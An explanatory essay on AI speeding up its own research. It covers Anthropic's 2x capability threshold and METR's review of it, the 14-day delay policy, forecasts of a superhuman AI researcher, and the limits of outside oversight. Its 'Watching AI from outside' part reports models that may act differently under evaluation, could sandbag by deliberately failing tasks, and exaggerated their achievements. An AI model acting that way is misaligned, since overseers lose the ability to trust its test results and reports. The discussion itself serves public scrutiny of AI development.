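Anthropic's safety policy treats a large speed-up in progress as a capability threshold. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause, rather than growth in computing power or other resources.

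METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up its own development. Part of the problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse. People also find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

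METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, so nobody could have said exactly when it passed 2x.

As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

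Including expectations makes sense if the aim is early warning, because a company that waits for clear evidence in its test scores will act late. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and a company could adjust it to suit its plans. METR's findings at least suggest that Anthropic did not declare the threshold met too early.

On 30 November, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei had also postponed training the company's latest model.

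At twice the old pace, 14 days brings about as much progress as four weeks did before. Anthropic would lose less progress than that under the rule, because its researchers can keep using existing models while they wait.

### Shorter forecasts and objections to them

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025 in which AI automates AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable than people. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier.

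Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of it before 2029, but METR's report changed their minds. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

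They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Several methods then give a date for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
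| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are fairly close together, but they aren't independent. Most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it, so an error in either would affect several methods at once. The methods also extrapolate from short records, of about a year or less.

The group's own model had also been badly wrong. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The model may have been too conservative, METR's estimate may be too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The earliest date in the table still comes from a version of this model. They say their modelling may contain errors but think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

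Not everyone was surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside forecaster, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people should have taken the AI companies' warnings more seriously. But the companies gain when investors believe progress is fast, so it was reasonable to discount what they said.

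Ramez Naam is sceptical that self-improving AI will lead to a sudden takeoff. The introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, credits him with predicting the rise of cheap solar power and batteries long before most people understood it. His record is good evidence that he can follow a cost trend when others ignore it. It is weaker evidence for his view of AI, because past trends may be a poor guide if the technology starts to improve itself.

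### Watching AI from outside

Hardly anyone ignores AI now, whereas Karikó and Weissman's paper had few readers in 2005. The main problem for outside observers is that AI companies hold the best evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could state its conclusions and disclose that the missing evidence was important, but readers can't check much of its reasoning.

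Unreleased models are part of this hidden evidence. Mowshowitz notes that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could support the view that progress had hardly changed. Outsiders had a similar problem judging Moderna in the mid-2010s, when it published little and looked much like Theranos.

Companies can also advertise a result without documenting it. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page technical document.

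A further difficulty is that an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas packet networks and vaccines worked the same way whether or not anyone was testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

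The 96% comes only from tests, so it doesn't show how well the model can tell a test from ordinary use. That also depends on how often it suspects a test when nobody is testing it. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. A model could in principle also hide its research ability by deliberately failing tasks, and evaluators might mistake this for a lack of skill. Owen and Bye found the opposite problem, with their models exaggerating what they had achieved.

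New laws will make some of the signs easier to see. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's law adds similar duties from January 2027. A published framework shows outsiders a company's thresholds, but not necessarily the data the company uses to decide whether it has crossed them.

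Independent auditors could look at more of that data. Illinois will be the first state to require annual audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human researchers before then.
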